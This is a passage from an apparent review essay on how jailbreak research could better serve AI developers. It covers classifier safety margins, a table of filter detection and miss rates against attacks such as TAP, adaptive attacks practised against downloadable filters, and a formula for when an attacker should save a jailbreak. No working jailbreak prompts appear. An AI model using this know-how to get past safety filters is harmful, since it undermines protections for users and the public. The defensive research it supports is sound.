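Academics could adopt parts of the scale with little extra work. To estimate capability gain, a researcher could give the same tasks to weaker public models without a jailbreak. If those models do as well as the jailbroken model, the jailbreak adds little. This comparison would fit alongside the academic measures of answer quality, which mostly assess how much a jailbreak damages the model's abilities.

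The draft covers only cyberattacks and comes from a company with a stake in how people rate jailbreaks of its products. Assessors could also disagree about how much an answer would help an expert. But even a rough common scale would help developers decide what to fix first and give authors something to report besides ASR.

### Filters that block fewer harmless requests

A filter can stop every jailbreak by blocking every request, so developers need to reduce missed attacks without blocking too many legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

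The margin of lower-risk requests that Anthropic blocks complicates the definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, lower-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and harmless work such as debugging. It blocks the first two and a large share of the third. A prompt that gets a blocked but lower-risk question answered has bypassed the filter, but Anthropic considers this minor. A paper that counted such answers as successes could report a high attack success rate (ASR) without showing that the model would help with anything Anthropic is really trying to prevent.

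Researchers can use these published categories to choose better test requests. If they report results for each category, developers can see whether an attack works for the prohibited uses.

When a model blocks harmless requests, its developer loses customers and the model becomes less useful to people who defend computer systems. Biologists had a similar problem with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that makes the biology classifier trigger on far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

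Filters have also begun to delay the release of new models. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out the steps the company was taking to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One was to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

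The statement does not specify whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests, or both. But it is unusually direct evidence of demand for better defenses, because the company was giving up revenue while it waited for them.

### Testing attacks against filters

Most jailbreak papers test a model with no filters around it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tested attacks against a model with a filter that checks the user's prompt and, if the prompt gets through, the model's answer. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both checks and the answer is harmful.

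Researchers ran ten published attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on seven models, using 417 harmful requests. They tried six filters one at a time and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. They concluded that earlier papers may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

The six filters varied widely in usefulness. The table shows how often each one flagged ordinary requests with no jailbreak applied, and how often TAP's attempts on GPT-4o got past it at both stages.

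| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | TAP attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 21% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 28% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 35% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 63% |

PromptGuard caught every TAP attempt, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detections are worthless in this test. The main conclusion still holds without it, because for every attack on GPT-4o, o3 missed at most 4% of attempts. The false alarm rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a filter might have to accept a poem about the Holocaust and reject one that glorifies it.

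The last column shows the share of attempts that got past the filter, not the success rate against the whole system. Without a filter, TAP succeeded on 41% of requests to GPT-4o, and 28% of its attempts got past LlamaGuard. The attempts that got past may not be the ones that produced harmful answers, so from these two figures alone, the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 28%.

For a fixed set of prompts, adding a filter can only reduce the number of successes. The prompts' ASR on the bare model is therefore an upper limit on their ASR against the full system, which can be much lower. Ranking attacks by bare-model ASR can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time on the bare model but a filter stops 95% of its successes, while another succeeds 40% of the time and the filter stops half. Against the full system, the first attack succeeds 4% of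 the time and the second 20%.

The limit applies only if the attacker keeps using the same prompts. Xin and colleagues ran published attacks without adapting them to the filters. A real attacker who got blocked would probably try something else, and could download a filter such as LlamaGuard and practice against it in private. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, mostly prompt injections, usually got past all four filters they tested. Xin and colleagues found that the attacks best at avoiding detection tended to be less effective overall, so adapting an attack to get past a filter may weaken it. An adaptive test would have to measure how much effectiveness an attacker loses when trying to keep that loss small.

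Bare-model tests are still useful. Many people run downloadable models with no filter, and the bare-model result applies directly to them. Developers use several layers of defense because any one of them may fail, so they also need to know how well the model resists a prompt that gets past the filter. But a paper that tests only the model should not claim to have broken a product that also has filters.

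### Companies that use other firms' models

A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on somebody else's model has different needs from the model's developer. The bank usually can't retrain the model, but it can choose a different one, add a filter, or limit what the chatbot can do, for example by letting it look up a balance but not move money. Research helps the bank if it makes one of those choices easier.

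Speed and price matter for such a company. In Xin and colleagues' tests, o3 was the most reliable filter but took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds. For a bank with a million conversations a day, o3 would cost about $9,600 a day and make every customer wait. The bank might do better to use LlamaGuard for ordinary questions and o3 only for requests that involve an account. It can't make this decision from a defense paper that reports only ASR.

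Comparisons between suppliers also help. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, so a buyer can compare them directly, which separate papers don't allow. It also published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defenses that some developers already use. A customer could ask a supplier which of those defenses it has. However, the bank's own instructions, tools and data may create weaknesses that a test of the supplier's model would miss, so the bank also needs tests it can rerun on its own system.

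Businesses also risk losing access to a model they depend on. Those that had built on Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks when it was suspended over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. A company in that position needs to know quickly whether a reported jailbreak affects its product and how serious it is, and it would benefit from having tested a second model in advance.

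### What outsiders cannot test

Conference reviewers are responsible for only some of the gaps between what papers provide and what developers and defenders need. Several practical obstacles also make it hard for academics to test complete commercial systems.

Many defenses are secret. Zhang points out that companies have good reasons to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it, so the literature can appear to lack defenses that companies already use. Researchers may also solve a problem that a company solved privately a year earlier, or test an attack that the company's filter already stops.

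Developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who sends hundreds of requests about weapons will look much like a criminal to an automated monitoring system, and the developer may close the account halfway through the experiment. This risk is higher for careful studies, because they need more requests and repetitions. Researchers don't face this risk with downloadable models, which may be one reason academics test them so often.

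Researchers also can't always tell which system they are testing. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. If an automated experiment doesn't check for the notice, it will record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. With other systems, a researcher who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter.

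Bounty programs give researchers permission to attack, but often bar them from publishing what they find. Applicants to OpenAI's biology program must sign a nondisclosure agreement, which under the GPT-5.5 rules covered every prompt, response and finding. A PhD student who wins $50,000 may therefore be unable to use the work in a thesis. Secrecy makes sense for a working method of getting dangerous biological information, but it also keeps other researchers from checking the result and learning which approaches failed.

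Competitions are another way to find jailbreaks. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A contest can attract people who would never write a paper, though its organizer chooses the targets and what counts as a win.

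A few organizations get much closer access. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, Johnson reports, and it has promised the US government early access to new models and their safeguards. Evaluators with such access could answer questions that no outside academic can. Developers would find it hard to give hundreds of university groups the same access, but they could let more researchers use a test version of a system with its filters on or off. Researchers could then measure how much each layer contributes without the developer revealing how the filters work.

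### Attackers who save their best methods

Tests based on known jailbreaks also miss any method that an attacker is keeping secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple model to show why an attacker might do this. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and fix it, and waiting for a more capable model makes each success more valuable.

Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which it has a 50% chance of ceasing to work. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and assume that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of a successful attack. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is:

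2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. The best time to wait is:

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. An attacker then does best to save a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months for about 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is two months, the attacker does best to use it immediately. Saving a jailbreak becomes worthwhile when its half-life exceeds about three months.

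This argument is based on incentives, and there is no direct evidence that attackers behave this way. Many criminals want money now, and one who waits may lose the jailbreak to a rival. The value of misuse may also grow faster or slower than it does in the model. But well-funded groups are known to stockpile software exploits, so it wouldn't be surprising if some did the same with jailbreaks.

If the model is roughly right, developers who look only at attacks that people have used so far would overestimate their safeguards. The model also suggests that ordinary attack research makes saving jailbreaks less attractive, because a saved jailbreak loses its value when a researcher independently finds and reports it. Faster discovery makes all saved jailbreaks lose their value sooner. But this works only if developers hear about the findings and fix the vulnerabilities, which a paper on a retired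 AI model does not achieve.

### Which papers meet which needs

The table matches the needs described above with the kinds of paper most likely to meet them.

| What defenders need | Kind of paper | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of attacks that work on many dangerous requests | New attack | How many serious requests one unchanged method can answer |
| To know how much a jailbreak helps an attacker | Severity analysis | Quality of the answers, compared with weaker models and search engines |
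| To know how much effort an attack takes | New attack or severity analysis | Attempts, skill, time and money per useful answer |
| To know whether the whole system holds | Test of a published defense | Success of adaptive attacks against the model and filters together |
| To know whether a fix covers similar attacks | Study of many attack variants | Success before and after the fix, including on variants the developer had not seen |
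| Filters that stop attacks without blocking customers | Defense | Missed attacks, false alarms, delay and cost |
| Findings they can reproduce and act on | Replication | How often the attack works on repeated attempts and on current versions |
| To choose between models or filters | Benchmark or SoK | Results under the same conditions for every product |

New attacks belong in this table, and developers pay more for a good one than for anything else in it. But to win a bounty, an attack has to do much more than beat an earlier paper's attack success rate by a few points. A developer reading a replication mostly wants to know whether the attack works on the current system, while an academic may want to know whether the original claim was true, even if the model no longer exists.

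### The case against product testing

Academics could reasonably object that testing companies' products is not their job. Developers have the money, the staff and full access to their own systems. If a university group spends a year finding holes in one company's filter, the company benefits most, and it may fix the holes before a conference publishes the paper. Anthropic, for example, replaced the relevant classifier in less than three weeks.

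General findings last longer. Qi and colleagues explained that safety training can affect mainly the first few words of a response. Their explanation was useful to anyone who trains a model, and they could develop it on models whose inner workings they could inspect. Zhang sees a similar division of labor, where showing that a system can fail "is often an academic problem" but making it robust requires engineering on a scale that universities can't match.

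Companies' priorities can also be too narrow. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware, though other safeguards may, and OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce abusive language. People targeted by scams or abuse might disagree with these priorities. If academics worked only on what developers reward, nobody independent would check whether the developers had chosen the right problems.

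These are good reasons to protect basic research, but they don't justify claims about products that nobody tested. A researcher who wants to explain why refusal fails can work on a small model without filters and say so. A researcher who claims that an attack threatens a chatbot's millions of users needs to show that it works with the chatbot's filters running, or at least against similar filters.

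General research may also be what developers need most in the long run. Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, fixing jailbreaks one at a time will never be enough, and developers will need research on how to limit the damage when a safeguard fails, which bounties for individual jailbreaks do not fund.
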